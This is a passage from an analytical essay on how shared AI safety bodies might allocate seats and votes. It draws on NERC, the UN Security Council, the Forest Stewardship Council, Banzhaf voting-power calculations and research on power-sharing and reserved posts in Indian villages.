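The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the power grid, gives the industry a vote on those standards but requires all its trustees except the chief executive to be independent of the industry. A committee representing power companies, customers and governments elects the independent trustees, so the industry still has some influence over who serves.

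Under NERC's traditional procedure, a team of specialists drafts a standard. Companies and other interested parties then vote on it in ten industry segments, including transmission owners, generators, large customers and government bodies. NERC averages the segments' shares of votes in favour, and the draft needs an average of at least two-thirds. NERC's trustees then decide whether to adopt the standard. In the United States, it becomes binding only if a government agency, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, approves it.

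An AI body could use the same method to stop its largest group from outvoting everyone else. In this invented vote on a testing standard, each segment has at least ten voters:

| Segment | In favour | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-model developers | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Open-model developers | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Businesses that use the models | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| Public-interest groups | 5 | 5 | 50% |

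The standard has 53 of the 70 votes, or 76%, but it narrowly fails because the average across the four segments is only 65%. The businesses that use the models cast more than half the votes but don't decide the result, and the open-model developers' objections count for much more than their share of the votes.

NERC reduces the weight of a segment with fewer than ten voters, giving each voter a tenth of a full segment. This rule would be awkward for an AI safety body because few companies build frontier models. If only five developers qualified, they would have half a segment's weight between them and might refuse to join. The body's founder could give them a full segment's weight instead, but then each of the five would have as much influence as eight of the 40 businesses in the example.

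Votes by segment can also delay rules that the public needs. Thomas notes that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject but can't impose consequences if the response is inadequate. NERC's trustees used a special procedure for such cases in 2024, after voters had failed to approve a standard meant to keep solar, wind and battery plants connected during grid disturbances. Months of voting would be a bigger problem in AI, because developers can replace their leading models within weeks.

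Thomas also borrows NERC's committee of technical experts from the industry, who can warn the board directly about new dangers. Each AI developer would appoint a safety officer to a similar committee. This would give the board access to what the companies' specialists know without giving any company another vote on its rules, although officers might hesitate to report their employers for fear of losing their jobs. Thomas suggests that the regulator could license the officers, which would make them personally accountable and give them a credential they could take to another company.

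NERC is also an example of a voluntary system that became compulsory. Its standards were voluntary when a blackout in 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Two years later Congress passed a law that allowed mandatory standards. Hassabis's plan for AI would also begin with voluntary testing, so Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Kahn, wants a "clear and precise roadmap" for making it mandatory. With a roadmap, that change would not have to wait for a disaster like the blackout.

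### Who decides what "frontier" means

The definition of a frontier developer determines which companies must follow the rules and, under most of these plans, which ones help write them. Established companies could benefit from a low threshold that imposed compliance costs on smaller rivals, or from a high one that kept those rivals from voting.

The Frontier Model Forum bases its own membership on a standard that rises as better models come into wide use. A general-purpose model counts as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. If the best of those older models scores 60 on a set of tests and the best new one scores 80, another new model that scores 65 still counts, so the definition includes more than the current leaders. But the result depends on which tests the Forum chooses, and its board represents the companies that are already members.

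Google and Thomas would start with a fixed computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations in training. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a small piece of text) processed, so a model with one trillion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Regulators can check such a figure fairly easily, but it measures the size of the training run rather than the danger of the model. A developer could stay just below the threshold, or train a smaller model on a larger one's answers and get similar abilities with much less computing.

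Google and Thomas therefore both want to replace the threshold with a capability test, but they disagree about who should write it. Google would let either a government standards agency or the self-regulatory organisation write it. Thomas would have the government supervisor decide, with the organisation only advising, because the organisation's members have an interest in where the boundary lies. Thomas would also let the supervisor designate individual companies that had arranged their business to avoid the rules. Anthropic has suggested financial criteria that apply to the company rather than the model.

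The planned Standards Authority, which has no supervisor, would write the benchmarks that determine whose models need evaluation. Governments may not accept its benchmarks. In November 2026 Australia announced mandatory rules for frontier AI companies, and Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no specific thresholds. A developer could be subject to Australian law but have no vote at the Standards Authority.

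### When rivals make rules together

Competition law limits what developers can agree among themselves. The Nasdaq dealers faced an antitrust case as well as the SEC's inquiry, and 24 firms settled with the US Justice Department in 1996. Companies can also use safety standards to exclude a competitor. In the 1980s American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that acting through a private standard-setting association did not exempt the steel makers from antitrust liability.

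The case closely resembles what open-model developers fear. A rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release might be justified for safety, but no open model could satisfy it, because copies remain on other people's computers. If only closed-model companies had voted for the rule, a court or a competitor would have good reason to question their motives. Seats for open-model developers would make the process fairer, but they wouldn't protect an agreement whose real purpose was to limit competition.

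Some kinds of cooperation carry much less antitrust risk than others. Sharing a newly discovered vulnerability doesn't affect anyone's prices or release dates, and the Frontier Model Forum says it designed its information sharing to comply with antitrust law. An agreement to delay products is much harder to defend. According to Axios, Hassabis wants his proposed body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grow. A court could see this as competitors agreeing to restrict supply.

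Thomas therefore wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for cooperation on safety. He suggests that until it does, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a legally protected voluntary agreement among developers. The Standards Authority's founders have announced neither kind of protection. Without one, the Authority's members would probably face moderate legal risk if they agreed on how to test models, but they would face much greater risk if they agreed to hold a model back.

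## How seats turn into votes, majorities and vetoes

A charter's drafters have to turn a principle such as "every region" or "the most capable countries" into a number of seats, then decide how many votes it takes to pass something. Both choices affect who has power. On the UN Security Council, for example, each of the 15 members has one vote, but most decisions need nine votes in favour and no vote against from any of the five permanent members. By a common measure of voting power, each permanent member has about ten times as much as each non-permanent member.

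### Dividing 40 seats among five regions

If the UN set regional quotas for the 40 seats on its AI panel, the simplest basis would be the number of states in each region. The United Nations' *Regional groups of Member States* lists 54 countries in the African group, 54 in Asia-Pacific, 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 29 in Western Europe and others, and 23 in Eastern Europe.

Dividing 40 seats in proportion to each region's share of the 193 states gives 11.19 seats each to Africa and Asia-Pacific, 6.84 to Latin America, 6.01 to the Western group and 4.77 to Eastern Europe. Seats must be whole, so the drafters need a rounding method. The largest-remainder method first gives every region the whole number in its share, which uses 38 seats. The last two go to the regions with the largest fractions left over, Latin America and Eastern Europe.

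The table below applies this method to three measures. The population figures date from about 2014, when the world had roughly 7.24 billion people. For computing power, the table uses the UN panel's estimate of 75% for the United States and 15% for China. It splits the remaining 10% evenly between the Western and Asia-Pacific groups, which is a guess. However that 10% is actually distributed, the Western group would get at least 30 seats and Asia-Pacific at least six. The numbers in brackets show the result if every region first receives two seats and the method divides the other 30.

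| Regional group | By states | By population | By computing power | UN panel in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 11 (10) | 6 (7) | 0 (2) | 8 |
| Asia-Pacific | 11 (10) | 23 (19) | 8 (8) | 10 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 (7) | 4 (5) | 0 (2) | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 (6) | 2 (3) | 0 (2) | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 6 (7) | 5 (6) | 32 (26) | 15 |

The choice of measure matters far more than anything else in the table. The Western group could claim between five and 32 seats. It has 15 on the actual panel, which is more than its number of states or its population would justify but less than half of what its computing power would.

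The two-seat minimum limits what the largest region can pass on its own. When seats are allocated by population, the minimum cuts Asia-Pacific from 23 seats to 19, which removes its majority on the council. When they are allocated by computing power, it cuts the Western group from 32 seats to 26, which is still a majority but one seat short of two-thirds. These thresholds matter only if a region's members vote together, which is doubtful for Asia-Pacific because it includes China, India, Japan and Iran.

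Rounding can also cause disputes. When seats are allocated by population, Latin America gets the last seat ahead of Asia-Pacific by less than a hundredth of a seat, so a small correction to the figures could reverse the result. Webster's method would give that seat to Asia-Pacific with the same figures. It divides each region's population by a number of people per seat, chosen so that ordinary rounding gives the right total. At 180 million people per seat, Asia-Pacific gets 24 seats and Latin America three. Newer figures would change the result again, since Africa now has more than 18% of the world's people and would be entitled to at least seven seats.

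The largest-remainder method has a stranger defect, which is that a region can lose a seat because the council has grown. If the UN divided seats by number of states, Eastern Europe would have five seats on a council of 37 but only four on a council of 38. The extra seat raises Eastern Europe's exact share from 4.41 to 4.53, but it raises Africa's and Asia-Pacific's from 10.35 to 10.63 each, so their fractional parts overtake Eastern Europe's. Americans discovered this problem after the 1880 census, when they saw that Alabama would lose a seat if the House of Representatives grew from 299 members to 300. Webster's method never has this problem, which is a good reason to prefer it for a body that expects to expand.

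### The Banzhaf index

The American lawyer John Banzhaf popularised a way to measure voting power in 1965. A coalition is any set of members who might vote in favour, and a member is decisive in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that member's vote. A member's Banzhaf index is the number of coalitions in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

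Suppose a council has four members. A has 50 votes, B has 30, C has 15 and D has 5. The table lists every coalition with at least 51 of the 100 votes and shows which of its members are decisive at three thresholds.

| Coalition | Votes | Decisive at 51 | Decisive at 67 | Decisive at 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 80 | A, B | A, B | Loses |
| A, C | 65 | A, C | Loses | Loses |
| A, D | 55 | A, D | Loses | Loses |
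| A, B, C | 95 | A | A, B | A, B, C |
| A, B, D | 85 | A | A, B | Loses |
| A, C, D | 70 | A | A, C, D | Loses |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | A | A | A, B, C |

At 51 votes there are ten decisive cases, and A has seven of them. Counting the other columns in the same way gives these shares of power:

| Member | Votes | Power at 51 | Power at 67 | Power at 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 70% | 50% | 33.3% |
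| B | 30 | 10% | 30% | 33.3% |
| C | 15 | 10% | 10% | 33.3% |
| D | 5 | 10% | 10% | 0% |

With a threshold of 51, B's 30 votes give it no more power than D's five, because each member can change the result only when it is A's sole partner. With a threshold of 86, A, B and C can each block every decision, so A's 50 votes give it no more power than C's 15. D has a seat, but its five votes can never change a result. If the threshold were 85, D would have an eighth of the power, because A, B and D could then win without C. A small country negotiating over a charter might therefore gain more from a lower threshold than from a few extra votes.

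The same calculation gives the Security Council figure. A winning coalition there needs all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones, so there are 848 possible coalitions. Each permanent member is decisive in all of them. An elected member is decisive only when exactly three other elected members have joined, which happens in 84. Each permanent member therefore has 16.7% of the voting power and each elected member about 1.7%, so all ten elected members together have slightly less power than one permanent member. This count ignores that, in practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision. Forethought attributes the nine-vote requirement to the smaller countries, which wanted the great powers to need support from several of them.

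The United States and China both belong to ITER, an international project to develop fusion power. Forethought notes that the European Union has about 45% of the votes there, while no other member has more than about 10%. If a simple majority of these votes decided everything, the EU could win with any one partner, and the other six members could outvote it only by all voting together. Of the 74 cases in which one member's switch would change the result, the EU would be that member in 62, which gives it 84% of the power by this measure. But ITER requires unanimity for its budget, for new members and for several other important questions. Every member has a veto on those questions, so each of the seven has a seventh of the power.

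### What the index leaves out

The Banzhaf index treats all coalitions as equally likely, which is unrealistic for a council that includes rivals. Suppose A and B never vote together. Then the only coalition that can reach the threshold of 67 is A, C and D, and B's share of the power falls from 30% to zero, although its votes and the rules haven't changed. With a threshold of 86, no decision could pass. The United States and China won't oppose each other on every question, but an index that leaves out their rivalry could badly overstate how much power a seat gives one of them.

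An alliance can also shift power between other members without making its own members stronger. If C and D always vote together, they act as a single member with 20 votes. When a decision needs 67 votes, the pair has 20% of the power, the same as C and D had between them before. But the share held by A, the largest member, rises from 50% to 60%, and the share held by B, the second largest, falls from 30% to 20%.

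The index also leaves out control of the agenda. If C's delegate chairs the council and can block a proposal from coming to a vote, C has a veto even at a threshold of 51, where its measured share of the power is only 10%. The index also omits a member's option to leave, which can give a strong state something close to a veto at any threshold.

These omissions matter less to founders comparing possible charters than to someone predicting next month's vote, because alliances change and a charter may have to last for decades. The index is useful for detecting rules that make a seat worthless from the start, like D's at 86, but it can't establish that a member will have influence.

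### Thresholds and double majorities

According to Forethought, a higher voting threshold makes it harder for a majority to exploit the minority, but it also slows decisions because more members have to agree. States that fear inspections will want a high threshold for ordering them. Others may want a low one because they fear a rival's unsafe model.

A double majority can protect two kinds of members. In the Council of the European Union, most laws need the support of at least 55% of the member states, or 15 of the 27, and those states must have at least 65% of the EU's population. Passing a law therefore takes the support of many small countries and at least some large ones. Germany, France and Italy together have well over 35% of the population, enough to keep a proposal below 65%. But the EU treaties require at least four countries to block a law on population grounds, so those three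 can't do it without a fourth.

The Multilateral Fund's committee requires separate majorities of developed and developing countries, so either group can block a decision. A shared AI safety body might have to balance governments, companies and the public as well as regions.

### The Forest Stewardship Council

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) has balanced both interests and regions for decades. The non-profit, founded in 1993, sets standards for responsible forestry, and its label appears on wood, paper and packaging. According to FSC's *Governance*, it has over 1,000 members, including timber companies, environmental groups and Indigenous peoples' organisations.

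The 2014 version of FSC's *Statutes* divides the members into economic, social and environmental chambers, each with a third of the votes in the General Assembly. Northern and Southern members each have half the votes in every chamber, which makes six groups with a sixth of the total each. Within a group, individuals can hold no more than a tenth of the votes, and organisations hold the rest.

New members dilute the votes of existing members in their own group but not in other groups. If 150 companies belonged to the Northern economic group, each would have about 0.1% of the total vote. If 30 organisations belonged to the Southern social group, each would have 0.5%. The timber industry therefore can't gain votes by signing up more companies.

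To pass, a motion needs a simple majority in every chamber and two-thirds of all votes, leaving out abstentions. Opponents can defeat it in two ways:

- Half of one chamber can block it, even though half a chamber has only a sixth of the total vote. If every Southern environmental member votes against a motion, for instance, the environmental chamber can't produce a majority for it.
- More than a third of all voters can block it even if every chamber has a majority in favour. A motion with 60% support in each chamber has only 60% overall, so it fails.

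Members can't permanently block a motion by staying away. The assembly's quorum is votes from more than half of each chamber's voting power. Under the 2014 Statutes, however, a matter that fails for lack of a quorum goes to another ballot, and the second such ballot needs no quorum.

In October 2022 the economic chamber blocked proposals to make the FSC label harder to abuse. The campaign group Earthsight reports the votes in *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*. A motion to track the volume of certified wood through supply chains won 74% of the total vote, including 90% in the environmental chamber, but 54% of the economic chamber opposed it. Since the chambers have equal weight, the social chamber must have been about 86% in favour. The opponents in the economic chamber were able to block the motion with about 18% of the total vote. A motion requiring companies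 that advertise a certain FSC certificate to handle some certified wood also failed, with 69% of the total vote in favour. FSC's *Motions Outcome* confirms that both motions failed but gives no vote shares.

A motion to change the culture at FSC's headquarters won only 52% of the total vote, so it would have failed the two-thirds test even without what Earthsight describes as another veto by the economic chamber. At the same meeting, 73% of the economic chamber supported a plan that Earthsight feared would let FSC expel members for denigrating it, but the social and environmental chambers rejected the plan, which was enough to block it. Giving every interest a veto can therefore protect a minority, in this case FSC's critics, as well as stop reforms. Earthsight focuses on the reforms.

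The dispute over tracking wood continued after the veto. FSC (2025) reports that members voted on 36 motions at their next assembly, in Panama, and passed one calling for a "roadmap" towards a digital system for checking volumes. This may have been a compromise that the veto forced on both sides, or just a weaker promise three years later. How companies act once they have to supply the data will help show which it was.

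Agenda control matters at FSC too. FSC's *Rules of Procedure for the General Assembly 2025* (2025) barred new motions during the meeting and let each chamber choose at most one existing motion for amendment. An amendment also needed signatures from ten members of each chamber. A survey of members, which counted everyone equally rather than applying the usual weights, set the order of debate for policy motions. A group with many members could therefore move its favourite motions up the list, although it gained no extra votes on them. The order mattered because any motion the assembly did not reach would lapse, and FSC's *Motions Outcomes* lists six that never came to a vote.

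The North-South division does not guarantee every Southern region a voice. A participant quoted in FSC Africa's *The core challenge* complained that the Congo Basin had only a fraction of the votes despite the importance of its forests, and that the chambers "have become silos". Another 2025 motion proposed a fourth chamber, for Indigenous peoples, which would have cut each existing chamber's share from a third to a quarter and given Indigenous members their own veto. The motion went to a vote but apparently failed, since FSC does not list it among those passed.

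### A version for states, developers and public-interest groups

A shared AI safety body could adapt FSC's rule. Suppose it had a council of 24 members with one vote each, divided equally into chambers for states, developers and public-interest groups. Each chamber would have four Northern and four Southern members. A decision would need at least five votes in every chamber and at least 16 overall.

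| Members who vote against | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One state | 23 | Passes |
| Four states | 20 | Fails, because the states are tied |
| Four developers | 20 | Fails, because the developers are tied |
| Four public-interest groups | 20 | Fails, because these groups are tied |
| Two members of each chamber | 18 | Passes |
| Three members of each chamber | 15 | Fails, one vote short of two-thirds |

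No single member has a veto. If the United States and China each had a state seat, either would need three other states to join it in blocking a decision in that chamber. Public-interest groups would gain the most compared with other plans for AI bodies, because any four of them could stop governments and companies from adopting a weak standard.

The Banzhaf index would give all 24 members equal power, since each chamber has the same number of members and the same rule. But the eight developers would probably find it easier to act together than eight states or eight campaign groups, because they all have to follow the standards and some have invested in other developers. On FINRA's board, the 12 public governors can outvote the ten industry governors even when those ten vote together. On this council, the other members could not outvote the developers, and four developers could block a rule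 that they all found expensive.

The founders could weaken this veto by requiring only three developers to support a decision, so that six would have to oppose it to block it within their chamber. They could also drop the separate developer majority and keep the overall two-thirds. All eight developers voting together would then need only one ally from another chamber to block a standard, because it would pass only if all 16 other members supported it. Dropping the separate majority seems a better starting point for decisions about particular models, where each developer has an obvious interest in the result. The stronger veto is easier to defend for technical standards, because the developers' knowledge could prevent a mistake.

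The North-South division would work differently from FSC's. China usually counts as a developing country at the UN, so Chinese companies could take most of the Southern developers' seats and American companies most of the Northern ones. Either group of four could then block any decision. This might reassure both countries that the council would not be used against them, but a dispute between them could stop the council's work.

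Someone also has to decide which chamber each member belongs in. At FSC, the board has the final say, and academics join the chamber that matches the main interest of their research. A university laboratory funded by an AI developer would be hard to place, because counting it as a public-interest member might give the developer an ally in a second chamber.

FSC shows that an organisation can run a rule of this kind with more than a thousand members, but it offers little evidence about whether powerful states would accept one. It has no chamber for states, places government-controlled bodies in the economic chamber and bars them from its board. Timber companies also have a commercial reason to compromise, because they want to use the FSC label. A shared AI safety body would need to offer developers something comparable, such as access to markets.

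### Consensus and the unspoken veto

Many international bodies avoid these calculations by deciding by consensus, which usually means that a proposal passes if no member formally objects. Even the smallest member then has a formal veto, but how much power the veto gives depends largely on what happens after someone objects.

If the charter provides for a vote when consensus fails, members know roughly how that vote would go. In the four-member council, with a threshold of 67, the other members can outvote C with 85 votes or B with 70. Only A can veto a decision, because the other three have just 50 votes. Even if the members always reach consensus without voting, they will tend to agree on terms that A can accept.

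Forethought notes that the executive board of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, rarely takes formal votes and tries to reach consensus. But the members still know one another's voting weights, including the American share, which is large enough to block any decision requiring 85% of the vote. A record of unanimous agreement at the IMF is therefore poor evidence that its members have equal influence.

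The UN General Assembly could approve the list of AI panel members by a vote, so American consent was desirable but not necessary.

FSC is unusually explicit about how consensus relates to voting. It defines consensus as the absence of "sustained opposition" rather than unanimity, and treats a motion that passes its chamber and two-thirds tests as meeting that definition. A single member therefore cannot prevent consensus, however long it objects.

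When a body has no vote to fall back on, a small state's objection can stop a decision, but the state may not dare to object. Suppose blocking a testing standard is worth 5 units to country D, but A supplies D with advanced chips worth 20. If D thinks there is a 30% chance that A will retaliate by cutting off the chips, its expected loss from objecting is 6 units, which is more than it would gain, so it stays silent. A can object at much less risk because D has little to withhold from it.

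Consensus also has a drawback for the body as a whole. In a survey cited by Forethought, people working at international organisations said that consensus rules made their organisations worse at solving problems, though they thought discussion among diplomats helped. On an AI safety body, consensus might hide an objection that a vote would have revealed. A state that stayed silent under pressure could later delay its tests or withhold its results.

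## Evidence on whether guaranteed representation reduces distrust

A country can still distrust a council after gaining the power to block its decisions. There is hardly any evidence on whether guaranteed seats on AI safety bodies reduce distrust. No published study seems to have measured whether they change how much governments, developers or the public trust these bodies.

Two recent survey experiments come close to testing whether guaranteed representation reduces distrust. In *Which Agency to Regulate AI?*, Rozas and Pérez-Durán showed 1,200 people in Spain invented profiles of an EU agency for AI that varied in how the management board represented member states, which interest groups took part and whether the agency's decisions were binding. In *Designing for trust*, Leidorf-Tidå and König (2026) gave people in Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden options that varied in the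 part different interest groups play in regulating AI. Both conference abstracts describe the design but give no results.

Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by describing the same council, with the same members, to two groups of people. One group would read that the charter guarantees Africa and China their seats, and the other that the organisers had chosen this year's members for balance. Since everything else would be the same, any difference in trust would come from the guarantee. The difference might be small, though. If 50% of one group trusted the council and 53% of the other did, researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. There are also too few governments to run the test on them.

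### Surveys on who should govern AI

Researchers have run several surveys on the broader question of who should govern AI internationally. In the largest, *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv asked 45,135 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China in the summer of 2024 to choose between pairs of proposals for an international agreement. The proposals had from 40 to 160 participating countries and were led by the UN, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together. Respondents strongly preferred broad participation, and in every country they preferred the UN as leader.

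This result favours inclusion but provides little evidence about reserved seats, because a country can join an agreement without sitting on its council. It also doesn't show why people liked broad participation. They may have thought it was fairer, or that an agreement among 160 countries would work better than one among 40. Gallego and colleagues list effectiveness as a possible reason and present their results as work in progress.

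Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used the same method with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each proposal prioritized either safety or innovation, put governments or technology firms in charge, and regulated AI nationally or internationally. Respondents chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. They preferred international to national regulation by only about a quarter of that margin.

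These averages understate the preferences somewhat, because the two proposals in a pair were the same on any given feature about 43% of the time. Allowing for this, respondents chose a safety proposal over an innovation one in about 61% of the pairs where the two differed, and an international proposal over a national one in about 53%. On average, respondents cared more about the purpose of the rules than about whether they were national or international. US respondents showed no clear preference for international regulation, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation.

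Trust also varies with nationality. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China. On AI, people in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the EU, technology firms and research institutes in between. Supporters of international cooperation trusted all of them more, including the rival government. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that across 25 countries, a median of 53% of adults trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

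A council with guaranteed seats for both powers would therefore include the government that each public trusts least. That might alarm people, or their own government's presence might reassure them, and we can't tell from these surveys which effect would be larger. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey that asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Of those who chose an option, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership, even though most of the sample thought it important for the United States to lead in AI. Many people apparently have no settled opinion, so their answers could change once an institution exists.

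### Indirect evidence from four other settings

Researchers have studied guaranteed representation or similar arrangements much more thoroughly outside AI, but only some of the outcomes they measured are close to trust.

| Setting | What the rules provide | How some cases got it and others did not | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries after civil war | Posts, territory or army commands for rival groups | The rivals negotiated it | Return to war |
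| Indian villages | The post of council head for a woman or a member of a lower caste | Officials rotated it by a mechanical rule | Spending, attitudes, later elections |
| German companies | A third of board seats for workers | It depended on the date of incorporation | Wages and investment |
| International organisations | Fairer or less fair procedures, as described to survey respondents | Researchers assigned descriptions at random | Stated confidence |

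The civil-war studies involve rivals whose distrust is most like that between hostile states, but they use the weakest method. The Indian studies use a far better one, but the people in them were not enemies.

### Power-sharing after civil war

In *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003), the political scientists Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie examined 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They recorded whether each settlement shared power in politics, territory, the armed forces and the economy. The more of these areas a settlement covered, the more likely peace was to last. This is encouraging for supporters of guarantees, but the sample is small, and some later researchers who defined power-sharing differently found that it made no difference or did harm.

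Bormann, Cederman and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Power Sharing* that the disagreement may arise because earlier studies usually looked for a direct link between formal rules and peace, without checking whether the rules had brought anyone into government. They cite an earlier finding that former enemies carried out about 75% of the political pacts in peace agreements, but only 55% of the territorial pacts and 34.5% of the military ones. The rules in Angola's 1991 peace agreement, for example, never produced the cooperation they called for.

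They therefore combined worldwide data on formal rules with data on which ethnic groups actually held power, and included countries that had never had a civil war. Their method separates the effect a rule has by bringing more groups into government from the effect it has in other ways, such as giving an excluded group hope of future seats. Most of the effect came from actual inclusion.

Inclusion also made rebellion by excluded groups less likely but fighting among the groups in government more likely. Lebanon had an elaborate system for sharing power between Maronite Christians, Sunni Muslims and Shia Muslims, and its civil war in 1975 was fought among groups in government.

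For an AI council, the nearest equivalent of a rebellion by outsiders would be a rival organisation. Seating both the United States and China might make a split into two camps less likely but make disputes inside the council worse. The figures on peace pacts also suggest that members would be more likely to keep a promise to give a rival a seat than one to let its inspectors see an unreleased model. A seat is a political concession and quite easy to carry out. Inspection is closer to a military pact, and former enemies carried out only about a third of those.

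### Guarantees of a seat and limits on power

*Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint* (Strøm, Gates and colleagues, 2017) compares how well three types of power-sharing worked in countries around the world from 1975 to 2010. Inclusive institutions, such as reserved seats, give particular groups a place in joint decisions. Dispersive institutions, such as federalism, give decisions to regional governments. Constraining institutions, such as independent courts that protect civil liberties, limit what anyone in power can do.

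Gates, Graham and colleagues (2016), in *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace*, found that only the constraining type of power sharing reduced the risk of civil war overall. According to Bormann and colleagues, the same research found that inclusive institutions helped only in countries with a recent civil conflict. Benjamin Graham, Michael Miller and Kaare Strøm found a similar pattern in the survival of democracies in *Safeguarding Democracy* (2017). Inclusive rules such as ethnic quotas helped only after a conflict, dispersive rules made post-conflict democracies less stable, and constraining rules helped in all settings.

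This evidence suggests an alternative to both guaranteed seats and vetoes. Country B, in the earlier example, feared that a majority would pass its test results to its rivals. A constraining charter would forbid the council to release those results, even if a majority wanted to, and let B take a breach to an independent tribunal. B would need no veto over other decisions, so the council could avoid much of the deadlock that vetoes cause. But B would have to trust the tribunal, which, unlike a domestic court, would have no police to enforce its rulings. A ruling in B's favour would also be of limited use once the results had leaked.

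### Why settlements are hard to compare

The main weakness of all this research is that peace settlements are not assigned at random. Cederman, Simon Hug and Julian Wucherpfennig emphasise in *Sharing Power, Securing Peace* that governments often share power because they expect a violent challenge. Countries that share power may therefore have more wars than others simply because they were in more danger to begin with. Conversely, rivals may agree to share power only where they already trust each other enough to make it work, and then the agreement gets credit for a peace that would have lasted anyway.

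Suppose 100 countries have just come out of civil war. In 40 hard cases, the chance of another war is 60% without power-sharing and 40% with it. In the other 60, it is 20% without and 10% with. Power-sharing helps in both groups, and if all 100 countries adopted it there would be 14 fewer wars. What a researcher would see depends on which 40 countries adopt it:

| Adopters | Wars among adopters | Wars among the others | Apparent effect |
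|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hard cases and 10 easier ones | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | 16 of 60 (26.7%) | 5.8 points more war |
| 10 hard cases and 30 easier ones | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 24 of 60 (40%) | 22.5 points less war |
| An even mix, as a lottery would tend to give | 8.8 of 40 (22%) | 21.6 of 60 (36%) | 14 points less war |

The same policy looks harmful in the first row and much better than it really is in the second. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing countries with similar incomes, histories and ethnic divisions, but they can't measure how much two leaders hated each other. The finding on constraining institutions has the same problem. Strøm and colleagues found that these institutions are comparatively rare in countries with current or recent civil conflicts, so they may look successful partly because calmer countries are more likely to have them.

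In a review of Cederman's book, Gent considers it good evidence that sharing power in practice makes civil war less likely. The book proposes that power sharing reduces grievances and builds confidence between the groups. Only the second effect is really about trust, and the absence of war doesn't show which effect was responsible, because two groups may keep the peace without trusting each other any more than before.

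Studies of AI bodies will face the same difficulty. If the founders give reserved seats to the governments that complain most, a later comparison will find more distrust among those governments than among other members, but this would not show that the seats had failed.

### Reserved posts in Indian villages

India comes closest to a real experiment. A 1993 constitutional amendment reserved at least a third of village council seats and a third of council head posts for women. In West Bengal, officials chose which councils had to have a woman as head by applying a fixed rule to a numbered list. Villages with and without a reserved head were therefore alike on average, which largely removed the selection problem.

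Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo, in *Women as Policy Makers* (2004), compared 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan, using villagers' complaints to find out what women and men each wanted. In both states, women complained more than men about drinking water, and councils whose head had to be a woman invested more in it. In West Bengal, the villages studied had about 24 new or repaired water facilities where the post was reserved for a woman, compared with about 15 elsewhere. In Rajasthan, men cared more about roads than women did, and roads were in slightly worse condition where the post was reserved.

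The guarantee therefore changed decisions as well as appearances. This is good evidence that a body can overlook subjects that matter to groups without members on it, such as the electronic waste that the African Union lists among the risks of AI. But the evidence comes from reserving the most powerful post on the council. A third of the ordinary seats were reserved for women in every village, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of those seats. The closest counterpart on the UN's AI panel is the co-chair's post that the rules reserve for someone from a developing country, rather than any of the other 38 places.

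In *Powerful Women* (2009), Lori Beaman, Duflo and colleagues studied attitudes in West Bengal after two rounds of reservations. They played villagers a recording of a leader's speech, read by a man or a woman. Where the post of council head had never been reserved for a woman, men rated the leader as less effective if the voice was a woman's. In villages where it had been reserved, experience had removed this bias, but men still said they preferred male leaders.

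The effects continued after the guarantee had moved to other councils. In councils where the head's post had been reserved for women at the previous two elections, almost twice as many women stood for and won unreserved seats as in councils where it had never been reserved. A guarantee can therefore help a group win places after it ends, although in this case that took about ten years.

Better performance did not immediately earn women leaders more approval. In *Unappreciated Service* (2004), Duflo and Petia Topalova found that villages where the position of head was reserved for a woman had more public facilities, of at least equal quality, and that people there were less likely to have paid a bribe. Yet these villagers were less satisfied with their facilities than people in other villages. Outsiders may well misjudge an AI testing council too, because the accidents it prevents are harder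 to observe than a water pump that villagers use every day.

The Indian research closest to distrust between groups concerns caste. Some villages must choose a council head from the scheduled castes, which other Hindus long treated as untouchable. For *Can Descriptive Representation Change Beliefs about a Stigmatized Group?* (2014), Simon Chauchard surveyed villagers in Rajasthan, using an MP3 player so that they could answer sensitive questions in private. Members of the dominant castes thought as poorly of the scheduled castes in villages with this requirement as in villages without it. But they were less inclined to discriminate against them, apparently because they thought discrimination had become less acceptable to their neighbours and under the law.

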